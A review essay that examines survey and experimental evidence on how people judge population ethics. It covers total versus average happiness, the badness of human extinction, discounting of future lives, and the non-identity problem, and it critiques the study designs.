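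Extra people mattered more when they were unhappy. As the larger civilisation grew from 100,000 to a billion people, ratings moved towards the civilisation with the better total by only 0.2 to 0.3 points in the happy version, but by 0.7 to 1.0 points in the unhappy one. The team takes this as further evidence that people respond more to the scale of suffering than of happiness. A dislike of size could produce the same pattern, because it would reduce the shift towards the larger happy civilisation and increase the shift away from the larger unhappy one. If totals moved ratings by about 0.55 points in both versions, and a dislike of size moved them 0.3 points towards the smaller civilisation, the two shifts would be 0.25 and 0.85, close to the actual averages. Study 3c had no neutral comparison that could rule this out.

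### Adding people who change the average

In Study 3d, 482 respondents compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with one of 2,000 people, half at +100 and half at +10, +50 or +90. Others saw the same choices with negative numbers. The instructions said that the two halves of the larger civilisation lived too far apart to meet, so inequality would cause no trouble.

The sums for the newcomers at -90 are as follows:

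- Civilisation A has 1,000 people at -100. The total is -100,000 and the average is -100.
- Civilisation B has 1,000 people at -100 and 1,000 at -90. The total is -100,000 - 90,000 = -190,000, and the average is -190,000 / 2,000 = -95.

B contains nearly twice as much suffering as A, and the 1,000 people at -100 are no better off in B. Totalism and the strict asymmetry both favour A, and only the average favours B, but respondents leaned towards B. In the table, ratings below 4 mean a preference for the better average, and ratings above 4 mean a preference for the better total.

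| Extra 1,000 people | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| ±50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| ±90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

The happy results are less uniform than the unhappy ones. Respondents thought that 1,000 extra people at +10 made the civilisation worse, although adding them raises total happiness from 100,000 to 110,000 while lowering the average to 55. At +50, only the people who answered quickly clearly objected. At +90, neither group objected on average, and those who reflected preferred to have the extra people. The objection is therefore to newcomers who are much less happy than everyone else. Neutrality doesn't explain this objection, because it implies that an extra person at +10 doesn't make things worse. When people rated single additions to a neutral world, the happy newcomer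 always raised the average, so the total and the average could not conflict.

Philosophers usually count such results against averagism. It also implies the "Sadistic Conclusion", that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Caviola and colleagues describe their respondents' answers as similar to this conclusion, though nobody in the study had to choose between adding happy and unhappy people.

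The team also argues that most people mix the two principles, because few gave the most extreme answers. In the choices with newcomers at ±10, 40% gave the strongest averagist answer and 7% the strongest totalist one. With newcomers at ±90, the shares were 17% and 16%. But the ends of the scale were labelled "much better", and an averagist who sees the average fall only from 100 to 95 has good reason to choose a milder answer. These percentages therefore don't show how many people strictly hold either principle.

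### Respondents against their own principles

After these choices, the team asked whether, in general, it is good or bad for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average. The mean answer was 4.85, on the good side of the midpoint. Respondents in the unhappy version thought it was bad (3.31) for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they suffer less than the average. Both answers conflict with the average choice in the main task.

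Most people did not contradict themselves in this way, however. The article reports that 27% of respondents in the happy version and 35% in the unhappy version gave a totalist answer to the general question and averagist answers to the choices. Even some of those in the happy version may have been consistent, if they imagined people at +90 rather than +10 when they agreed that new happy people are welcome. The answers are harder to reconcile in the unhappy version, where people said that it is bad for new miserable people to exist and then chose a civilisation with 1,000 more of them.

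The team thinks respondents saw two separate civilisations and judged each as a whole, rather than seeing the choices as being about adding people. Everyone in A lives at -100, while half of the people in B are slightly better off, so B looks like an improvement even though nobody's suffering has eased.

The conflict doesn't show which answer people would give up if someone pointed it out. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, ran an online experiment with 600 people on this kind of conflict. Participants could endorse principles of population ethics and then judged particular cases. The title of a later version, *Concrete Over Abstract* (2022), indicates that judgments about cases tended to prevail over principles. So we shouldn't assume that the respondents in Study 3d would keep their totalist principle once they noticed the conflict.

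### What the prompts to reflect changed

In Studies 3c and 3d, the researchers told the quick group to follow their first gut reaction and the reflective group to think long and hard and not follow that reaction blindly. They expected the reflective group to give more weight to totals, because comparing totals takes an extra step of multiplication.

Reflective respondents gave more totalist ratings in all ten comparisons in Study 3c and all six in Study 3d. In Study 3c, their ratings averaged about 0.6 points higher in the happy version and 0.35 points higher in the unhappy one. The differences in Study 3d were about the same size, but the one for unhappy populations could easily be due to chance. Greater caution probably doesn't explain these results, since it would have pulled every rating towards the midpoint, but the rating for 100,000 people at +90 moved away from it.

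These shifts are modest. Even the reflective group preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50, and leaned towards adding 1,000 people at -90. Caviola and colleagues write that many people may support a broadly totalist position, especially after careful reflection. That claim goes well beyond the data if it means people accept whichever outcome has the larger total.

In the online discussion *the psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers says that people tend to revise their opinions after more careful reasoning. But different people received the two prompts, so the team never observed anyone revising an opinion. There was also no group without a prompt, so hurrying may have made people more averagist, rather than reflection making them less so. Some respondents who were told to distrust their first reaction may also have looked for a different answer because they thought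 the researchers wanted one.

### Why the average attracts people

One explanation is convenience. In Studies 3b and 3c, the question stated the happiness level of each civilisation, which was also its average, while respondents had to work out the total themselves. An experiment that displayed both figures produced very different results. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British adults to divide a health budget between two groups of people. In some rounds one group did not exist yet, and participants could spend part of the budget on bringing it into existence. The screen showed the total, average and minimum health of the whole population. By the researchers' estimates, 63% of participants maximised total welfare and only 22% maximised the average. (The percentages seem to be based on 79 of the 115 participants.)

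The display may have made totals easier to care about, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Health ran from 0 to 100, with no equivalent of a life at -90, and participants allocated resources instead of rating finished worlds. In addition, 54% would create people only if the new group could reach some minimum level of health. Convenience also doesn't explain Study 3d well. Averagist answers were common there even though each larger civilisation had people at two levels of happiness, so respondents had to calculate the average as well as the total.

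The tendency to focus on proportions, which also affects how people judge rescues, fits Study 3d better. A respondent may notice, without calculating anything, that everyone in A suffers at -100 but only half of the people in B do. Earlier researchers found that this tendency weakens when people reflect, as the averagist answers did here.

Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people picture the population as a single life, as they may have done in Study 1a. A life spent half at -100 and half at -90 is better than an equally long life spent entirely at -100. But respondents in Study 3a took population size into account, which someone who pictured only a single life would not do.

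Worries about crowding probably affected the results of Study 3a more. Several respondents mentioned crowding in their comments, despite the spare planets. Respondents may also have doubted that ten billion people could all stay happy for millions of years, and extra planets would not remove that doubt. But crowding cannot explain why people care about averages, because it should have put them off the larger unhappy civilisations they chose in Studies 3b and 3d.

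### Did respondents understand the questions?

After respondents made their choices in Study 3b, the team checked whether they understood the two principles. Four in five knew which civilisation had the higher average, but only 47% saw that the totals were equal. When the team asked for the smaller civilisation's total, 35% of the happy group and 26% of the unhappy group got it right. More than a third gave one person's level, such as 60, as the total for all 4,000 people.

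Someone who mistakenly believes that the civilisation at +60 also has the larger total might choose it for totalist reasons. The team therefore repeated the analysis without anyone who had made a mistake on the questions about totals, and the pattern stayed the same. This is good evidence that confusion about totals did not create the preference, but it is not conclusive. Participants were asked for the totals only after choosing, so even those who calculated them correctly may not have done so before they chose.

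In comments that Reinstein highlights, The Unjournal's anonymous Evaluator 2 asks more broadly whether the answers are moral intuitions at all, or just random behaviour by people forced into a utilitarian framework. Random answers would average about 4, not 2.35, and would not fall steadily as the larger civilisation's level dropped from +90 to +70 to +50. But this pattern shows only that respondents paid attention to the levels, not that they had thought about what the totals meant.

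The evaluator also calls excluding people who reject the assumptions a "double-edged sword", since they may have good reasons. In Study 3d, 67 of the 613 recruits did not accept that lives at negative levels are not worth living. Someone who thinks even a wretched life is better than none could want the extra people at -90 without caring about averages. The pattern did not change when the team included everyone it had excluded, but some of those who accepted the assumption may have privately disagreed with it too.

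Another objection is that happiness may not be suited to arithmetic. The evaluator points out that people adapt, so someone at +100 will probably drift down and someone at -50 will probably drift up. If respondents had this in mind, the gap between +60 and +40 should have seemed smaller, which makes their preference for +60 more surprising. It is a more serious problem if respondents doubted that a life at +60 contains exactly one and a half times as much happiness as a life at +40. A totalist who thinks it contains twice as much would not see the totals in Study 3b as equal and would choose the smaller civilisation. Caviola and colleagues concede that a happiness scale may be more like a rating of beauty than a measurement of mass, though they suspect that few respondents objected to multiplying happiness.

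The choice about newcomers at -90 avoids this problem, because 1,000 more people with lives not worth living make the total worse whatever numbers we assign to degrees of misery.

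## Human extinction: deaths of existing people and the loss of future ones

Unlike a choice between imaginary civilisations, human extinction affects people who already exist. It would kill everyone alive as well as prevent everyone who might have lived later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separated these two losses by comparing three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
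- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. The first difference is 99 times as great in deaths, but only the larger war ends human history. He thought the second difference "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He believed most people would consider the first difference greater.

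Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the deaths unspecified, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Respondents ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The researchers describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

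That is a much stronger judgment than calling extinction bad. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and most felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it.

### How much the future has to matter

Let *D* be how bad killing everyone alive would be, and *F* how bad losing humanity's whole future would be. If humanity is certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe, the first difference is 0.8*D* and the second is 0.2*D* + *F*. The second is greater only if *F* is more than 0.6*D*. With eight billion people alive, someone could think losing the future is as bad as four billion deaths and still say the first difference is greater.

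But recovery may not be certain. If its probability is *p*, the smaller catastrophe also carries an expected loss of (1 - *p*)*F*. The first difference becomes 0.8*D* + (1 - *p*)*F* and the second 0.2*D* + *pF*, so the second is greater only if (2*p* - 1)*F* is more than 0.6*D*. A respondent who thinks humanity has at most an even chance of recovery should therefore choose the first difference as greater, however much she values the future.

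Changing 99% to 80% also made it easier to agree with Parfit. In his version, *F* would have to exceed 0.98*D* even if recovery were certain.

### What people answered

The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students to one version of the question. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

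| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people's answers to the plain question. The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other way. They made up 8% to 22% of each British and American group, and a third of the Oxford students in the plain case. Some of them may have thought that the survivors of a catastrophe would be better off dead, or that the planet would be better off without us. If we count everyone left out as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall from 23% to 19% in the plain case and from 77% to 67% in the last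 one, but the pattern stays the same.

Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism channels, who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected in the plain case, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This is hardly surprising in a group chosen for that priority, but it shows that the question can detect Parfit's view in people who already hold it.

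### Extinction without killing

The sterilisation scenario is the most relevant here because humanity would end without anyone being killed. The smaller catastrophe makes 80% of the world's population infertile, and the larger one makes everyone infertile. The researchers expected respondents to think less about immediate harm in this scenario, and so to find extinction uniquely bad more often.

The British results fit this well, since the share rose from 23% to 47%. The American share rose only from 19% to 29%, which fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Across both countries, 39% found extinction by sterilisation uniquely bad, compared with 22% for extinction by killing. Killing therefore seems to explain part of the default answer.

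More surprisingly, most people still chose the first difference. In the algebra, sterilisation replaces *D* with something much smaller, the badness of making everyone infertile, so people need to give the future far less weight to judge the second difference worse. Yet 53% of the British respondents and 71% of the Americans thought it was worse to go from no infertility to 80% than from 80% to the end of humanity. They may have cared a great deal about people who want children and cannot have them, or many may not have thought about the centuries that would follow, because this version contained no reminder. The main studies did not combine sterilisation with the reminder, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

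The people who did find extinction by sterilisation uniquely bad may also have been thinking of those already alive. If everyone became sterile today, a twenty-year-old would turn eighty in a world with almost nobody under sixty to grow food or staff hospitals. If a fifth of people could still have children, there would at least be some younger people. So total sterilisation could be far worse for existing people than 80% sterilisation, even if future lives have no value.

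In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, Parfit considers a purer version of the question, asking whether it would be bad if human history ended because there were no future people. Some optimists, he writes, would answer no even though they think most lives are worth living, because they hold a strict person-affecting view. Someone with this view could still object to sterilisation, but only because of what it does to the people it affects. A survey testing the view would need to describe a last generation that freely chooses to have no children and lives comfortably until death.

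### Priority for the living, or not thinking about the future?

Respondents given the reminder read about the same catastrophes, but were also asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could still have a long future if it survived, even after losing most of its people. This raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by about 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences by default.

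That is probably right for many respondents, but besides directing their attention, the reminder suggested that recovery was possible, which would raise *p* for anyone who had pictured the survivors slowly dying out. The request to consider "the long-term consequences" was in bold type, so some people may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation either, since half of the British respondents and about 60% of the Americans still chose the first difference after the reminder. These respondents may give priority to existing people, expect the future to be short or mediocre, or think that losing it is bad but less bad than billions of deaths. The Americans in the preliminary study expected the future to be only slightly better than the present (4.48, where 4 means about as good), and those who were more hopeful about it judged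 extinction to be worse (*r* = 0.51).

The last version removes some of this doubt. In it, if humanity survives, people live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, and humanity recovers fully even from the smaller catastrophe. Anyone who cares only about the deaths of existing people should still choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. But only 23% of the British respondents and 33% of the Americans chose it. Even if all of them cared only about those deaths, they would be a minority of the respondents who ranked the outcomes as expected.

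The other 77% and 67% may still give future people less weight than existing ones. If the future is long enough, the lives in it could outweigh eight billion deaths even for someone who counts each future life as a thousandth of a present one. Respondents never had to say how many future lives would make up for one death, so the study can't measure a partial priority for existing people, though it can reject an absolute one.

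In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) describes people's views on extinction as relatively unstable. He notes that small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but that the effects may be especially large for questions about extinction because they are hard and most people have not thought about them much.

The researchers suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected. As evidence, they report that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the three trick sums that Spears also used, were more likely to find it uniquely bad, though the association was weak. The article gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, but this looks like a misprint for 1.16, which its coefficient of 0.15 implies. Like Spears's correlations, this one shows little about the effect of reflection. The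 reminder is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random.

### Happy people or humanity itself?

Someone can find extinction uniquely bad without thinking that adding happy people makes the world better. Parfit saw that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of a vast sum of happiness. Others, who think that a mere sum of happiness has little value, would regret the loss of future achievements in science, art and the pursuit of a just world.

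A third reason someone might want to prevent extinction is that they value humanity as something that already exists and deserves preserving. Andreas Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come, while others want to conserve humanity itself. Mogensen lists Frick in the second group. Frick also defends the asymmetry, so a person can consistently think that we have no reason to create happy people for their own sake but strong reason to prevent extinction.

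The zebra version suggests that ordinary people may reason in a similar way. The researchers included it because they thought people would focus less on the immediate harm to animals, and they chose zebras because their extinction would probably have little effect on humans. Nearly half of the British respondents found the zebras' extinction uniquely bad. Many of them were probably thinking about the loss of a species rather than the lost happiness of zebras who would never be born, and they could have thought the same way about humans.

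In the preliminary study, respondents rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). The mean was 4.45. Someone who believes in neutrality should answer 1, not 4, because she denies that the world gets better. People who gave higher ratings were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, so these ratings account for about 5% of the variation in judgments about extinction. Either people call extinction bad mostly for other reasons, or the questions measured their views poorly.

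The best evidence that people care about future welfare is that, in both countries, the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad was about 27 points higher with the very good future than with the reminder. If respondents wanted only the species to survive, its members' happiness should not have mattered. But the version with the very good future also presented recovery as certain rather than merely possible, and it added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. That gave respondents who cared about culture more than happiness a new reason to find extinction uniquely bad.

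In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people compared a humanity of one million people at a time that lasts 300,000 years with one of a billion at a time that lasts 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same, and people preferred the humanity that lasted longer. The researchers take this as support for the idea that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond welfare.

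The result fits that idea, but a dislike of crowding could also produce it, and probably affected Caviola and colleagues' civilisation studies too. Comparing one million people for 300 years with one million for 300,000 would remove the crowding but bring back the difference in total happiness. A more informative question would describe a future in which humans die out and equally happy beings of another kind replace them. That replacement would be an almost total loss to someone who values humanity but no loss to someone who wants happy lives.

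### Extinction among other priorities

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly what people think is bad about extinction. In surveys of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese people, 66% to 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons the first American group endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

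The first of these is about achievements and the third is about the victims. The second, a duty to protect future generations, is ambiguous. It could mean a duty to make sure they exist, but we usually protect people from harm, and after extinction there would be nobody to protect.

People's views on how much priority extinction deserves also depended on the question. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the second American group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average:

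| Issue | Mean rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.63 |
| Poverty | 2.84 |
| Education | 3.45 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 |
| Law and order | 5.05 |
| Human extinction | 5.32 |
| Transport | 5.86 |
| Car crashes | 6.67 |

Respondents disagreed strongly about extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rankings was 2.73, the largest of the eight issues. If people had spread their answers evenly over all eight places, it would have been only 2.29. So many respondents must have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, and few can have ranked it sixth.

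Extinction this century would also kill people who are alive now, so a preference for them over future people does not easily explain the ranking. Coleman and colleagues mention this preference as a possible explanation but acknowledge that they did not examine it rigorously. The median American thought extinction this century had a 5% chance of happening, which in a population of eight billion amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting people who would never be born. Someone who cared only about existing people and took their own estimate seriously would have good reason to rank extinction near the top. Those who ranked it near the bottom may have doubted that governments could do much about it, or may not have multiplied small probabilities by large numbers.

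In fact, respondents wanted the probability to be much higher before extinction became the top priority. The median requirement was 30% in the first American survey and 40% in the Chinese one. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median requirement for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and three other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either.

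The control groups in Coleman and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on their suggestion that these priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from -3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), the control group scored +0.54 in the city experiment, leaning towards preventing extinction, but -0.68 in the course experiment, leaning towards the other issue. The experiments took place only two months apart, and both recruited Americans through Prolific. In the city experiment, the question described extinction as "the entire human population being killed", and respondents had not yet estimated how likely it was. In the course experiment, they had already done so. Either difference might have changed the answers, and the researchers did not test them separately.

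## Lives now, lives later, and lives that depend on our choice

People who rank healthcare above preventing extinction may care more about people alive today than about people who will live later, or they may care more about people who will exist in any case than about people whose existence depends on the choice. Only the second preference bears directly on whether it is good to create happy people. Suppose a flood barrier would save a thousand people from drowning in 2100, and these people will be born whether or not it is built. Someone could give their lives less weight because they come later, or give them full weight, without having any view on whether it would be good to create a thousand extra people.

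### How many later lives equal one life today?

Economists usually measure a preference for the present with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, estimated discount rates for lives from telephone surveys of more than 3,000 American households. In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government can afford to save only one of these groups, and saving either would cost the same. Most respondents then answered the question again with a different number of later lives.

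| Delay | Later lives worth one life today (median) | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | about 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | about 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | about 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | about 44 | 3.8% |

The median respondent did not discount future lives at a constant rate. At a constant rate *r*, one life today is worth *e*^(*rT*) lives *T* years from now. If the five-year rate had applied for a whole century, the median respondent would have valued one life today as much as about 20 million lives a century from now, but the actual figure was 44.

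The median of 44 for the 100-year delay is sensitive to a few responses, because 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people in a century. If another 3% had done the same, the median would have been 70. About 10% of respondents preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

These numbers seem to reflect a preference for saving lives sooner rather than a priority for existing people. Later lives lost more than half of their weight in the first five years, but almost everyone whom a programme could save five years from now is already alive, as are many of the people it could save in 25 years. So most respondents were already favouring some existing people over others, depending on when they would die. Only the longest delays mainly concern people not yet born, and even those people would exist whichever programme the government chose.

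Respondents also gave living people very different weights depending on their age. When Cropper and colleagues asked about medical programmes for different age groups, the median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as valuable as saving about seven 60-year-olds. That is close to the ratio for a delay of 25 years, but it doesn't imply that 60-year-olds are less real to people than 20-year-olds.

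In the survey with delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% of those who always chose the present said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and another 15% said the future is uncertain. Neither reason implies that a later life matters less. For example, a respondent who expects a cure for pollution-related cancer by 2050 thinks the later programme will save fewer people than it promises. About 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like a preference for the present.

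Self-interest seems to explain less than one might expect. In the national survey, 40% of respondents said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than the others to choose to save lives now. Older people did discount later lives more heavily, and so did people with children under 18 at home when the delay was 25 years or longer. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still young.

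### Asking in another way

Small changes to a question about time can produce very different discount rates. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review that mostly covers choices about money, describes an experiment in which people named the sum in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one. When people instead named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, which makes a future dollar worth half a present one.

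People also seem to care more about a delay when their attention is drawn to it. In another experiment in the review, one group of students would pay about as much for a restaurant voucher valid immediately as another group would for one valid from six months later. But when students considered moving the date, it mattered to them, and those with the immediate voucher wanted $23 to wait. Cropper's question similarly put "now" and "25 years from now" side by side, which may have led respondents to think the date was supposed to matter.

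Frederick and colleagues argue that most of these studies fail to isolate time preference, the tendency to give less weight to a benefit only because it comes later. People may also discount a later benefit because they doubt it will arrive, which lowers the benefit they expect. The researchers suspect that many choices would imply much lower discount rates, perhaps even zero, if studies removed such influences. Doubt alone could explain all of Cropper's results on saving lives only if respondents who valued all lives equally believed that fewer than half of the promised lives would be saved after only five years. But doubt and the expectation that technology will solve the problem could easily explain part of the discount.

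Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, applied this criticism directly to lives. He gave 401 respondents different versions of the life-saving question and found that the estimated preference for the present varied greatly with the wording. Many versions showed no preference for current generations.

In one version, respondents chose between a programme that would save 300 people in their own generation and nobody later, and one that would save 100 people in each of three generations (their own, their children's and their grandchildren's). About 80% chose the second. Both programmes save 300 people, so someone who only adds up lives, and gives later lives even slightly less weight, should choose the first. But the second divides the benefit equally, and a respondent might give her grandchildren's generation a little less weight and still think it unfair to leave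 it with nothing.

### Your generation or your grandchildren's

In a much larger British survey, Graham, Bland and colleagues tried to remove the appeal of equal shares (*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, 2017). They asked nearly 10,000 adults questions about generations in face-to-face interviews. Some participants chose between three health policies that would each save six million lives. The first version of the question included a policy that saved the same number of people in each generation, and the second replaced it with one that saved more people in each successive generation.

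| Policy | Millions saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generation | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| B | 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
| C, version 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 54% | not offered |
| C, version 2 | 1, 2, 3 | not offered | 51% |
| No preference | | 8% | 5% |

In the second version, policies A and C contain the same three numbers in reverse order, so they save the same number of people and are equally unequal. A gives the largest share to the participants' own generation, and C gives it to their grandchildren's. Anyone who discounts later generations should have chosen A, but more than twice as many participants chose C as chose A.

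One reason for caution is that C was a compromise in both versions, giving the participant's own generation less than A did and more than B did. People often pick a middle option when they are unsure, and C's popularity hardly changed when its numbers did. Participants also had to tell an interviewer which policy they preferred, and A was visibly the selfish choice. Cropper's respondents could favor the present without looking selfish, because the people they would save from pollution this year were strangers.

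The questions also made people think of their families. People who had never had responsibility for a child were more likely than parents to choose A. Parents' concern for their own children could explain both this result and the apparently conflicting American finding that parents of young children discount later lives more heavily. In the American survey, saving people now protected those children while they were young, whereas the British card listed the children's generation separately.

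When Graham and colleagues replaced lives with disastrous floods that damage homes and infrastructure, support for policy A, which most favoured the participant's own generation, rose to about 30%. They asked these questions during and after a winter of severe flooding in Britain, so the danger may have felt closer. A was still less popular than C, which 40% chose in both versions.

*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports that most people surveyed in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019 said they cared about future generations. The study separates this concern from people's beliefs about whether a policy will work and their trust in the institutions that would carry it out. The distinction also matters for Cropper's results, because someone who distrusts the government may prefer a programme whose results she can see this year.

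The evidence doesn't support a single exchange rate between present and later lives. Many people favour the present when a question emphasises dates, and many stop doing so when it mentions their children and grandchildren. But the participants' median age was around 50, so the children they had in mind would mostly have been born already, and perhaps some of the grandchildren too. Their answers therefore provide little evidence about how people value those who will exist only if we decide to create them.

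### A healthier child or a different child

Our choices often affect who will exist as well as how well people live. Parfit illustrated this with two diseases that are mild for a pregnant woman but would leave her child with a disability. Doctors can treat the first during pregnancy, so the child is born healthy. They cannot treat the second, but it passes within two months, so a woman who tests positive before conceiving can wait. If she waits, she will conceive from a different egg and sperm, and so have a different child, without the disability.

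Suppose a health service can afford only one of the two testing programmes, and each would prevent the same number of disabilities. Treatment during pregnancy makes particular children better off than they would have been. Waiting makes no child better off, because the child with the disability would never have existed if the mother had waited. If that child's life is worth living, it is hard to say the mother harmed the child by not waiting. Yet many people think waiting would have been better. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining this the non-identity problem.

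On a strict person-affecting view, only the treatment programme does any good for the children. Parfit held that the two programmes are equally good, which he called the no-difference view. McMahan thinks both kinds of benefit matter, but a benefit to a particular person matters more. If the benefit of waiting counts half as much, for example, the waiting programme is better only if it prevents more than twice as many disabilities.

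In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Keyur Doolabh, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested a real case of this kind, the Zika virus. The virus usually causes mild illness, but infection during pregnancy can leave the child with severe brain abnormalities. Mosquito repellent can protect a pregnancy from infection. Contraception lets women delay pregnancy until the danger has passed, which means they have different children from the ones they would otherwise have had.

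The researchers recruited 763 readers of the online magazine Aeon in January 2017. At first, 52% preferred to fund repellent, 37% preferred contraception and 11% had no preference. After they read an explanation of the non-identity problem, the average moved slightly further towards repellent, from 4.26 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, mostly because some supporters of contraception no longer had a preference. The share with no preference rose to 19%. On Parfit's view, someone who thinks the two options are equally effective should have no preference.

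People's explanations suggest that the initial majority for repellent had little to do with identity. The most common reason for choosing repellent was that contraception limited reproductive freedom, although the researchers meant to describe an offer of contraceptives, not a ban on pregnancy. Others thought repellent would work better, even though they were told the options were equally effective. Some supporters of contraception wanted to limit population growth, a concern that also complicated the surveys about large populations.

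Only 135 people mentioned non-identity when they explained their second answer. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced them, 5 that it had influenced them somewhat, and 14 that it had been decisive. The other 628 people did not mention it. Some of them may have thought it irrelevant, and others may not have understood it. The article's abstract nevertheless gives the impression that most of the sample denied being influenced. Explaining an answer was optional, and a single researcher categorized the explanations.

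About half of the sample would have switched to the other option if it had prevented up to 100 more cases, which suggests that those people gave at most limited priority to particular children. The share who said they would never switch was 28% before the explanation and 33% after it, an increase that could be due to chance. Refusing to switch does not necessarily show that someone prioritized particular children, since a third of those who would never choose contraception objected that it restricted reproductive freedom.

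An earlier survey by the same team, *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, recruited people through Mechanical Turk. A larger majority chose mosquito control, 65% to 28%, but explaining the non-identity problem did not significantly change people's choices. Both surveys suggest that people prefer the person-affecting option mostly for practical reasons.

Zika is also a more complicated case than Parfit's. Contraception benefits women who want to avoid pregnancy, whatever it does for future children. The earlier article argues that mosquito control can also change who is born, because even putting on repellent or taking a different road home may slightly alter the time of conception. Mosquito control would then protect some children who would have existed anyway and replace others. Nobody could tell the two groups apart, so respondents never had to choose against an identifiable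 child.

### Can a policy harm people who owe their existence to it?

Doolabh and colleagues also asked about Parfit's "Depletion" case, in which a society can either ration its resources or use them up now and leave people in the distant future with a much lower quality of life. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in 200 years the people alive under one policy would be entirely different from those alive under the other. About 81% agreed that depletion would be harmful, although the people living with its effects would not have existed without it.

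Philosophers usually define harming people as making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Respondents may instead have thought that we can harm people by giving them a bad start in life, even if they would not otherwise have existed. But they may also have pictured the same future people living better lives if we conserved resources. In that case, they were expressing concern for later people who will exist whatever we choose, and their answers belong with the evidence about discounting.

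Opinion was more divided about a 14-year-old girl who has a child now rather than waiting and having a different child later. On average, respondents were neutral about whether her choice was wrong or harmed the child, while most thought depletion was both wrong and harmful. In both cases the choice determines who will exist, so something else must explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people may already have firm opinions about conservation. Respondents might also have been reluctant to blame a 14-year-old, or have thought that depletion would harm people alive today by polluting the air.

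None of these cases shows that people value creating extra happy lives. The woman who waits and the girl each have one child either way. A person can think that if a child will be born, it is better that the child be healthy, and still see no reason to have a child at all. Such a person rejects the strict person-affecting view about which child should exist but accepts neutrality about whether another child should. People could therefore agree completely with Parfit about the two testing programmes and still be neutral about making happy people.

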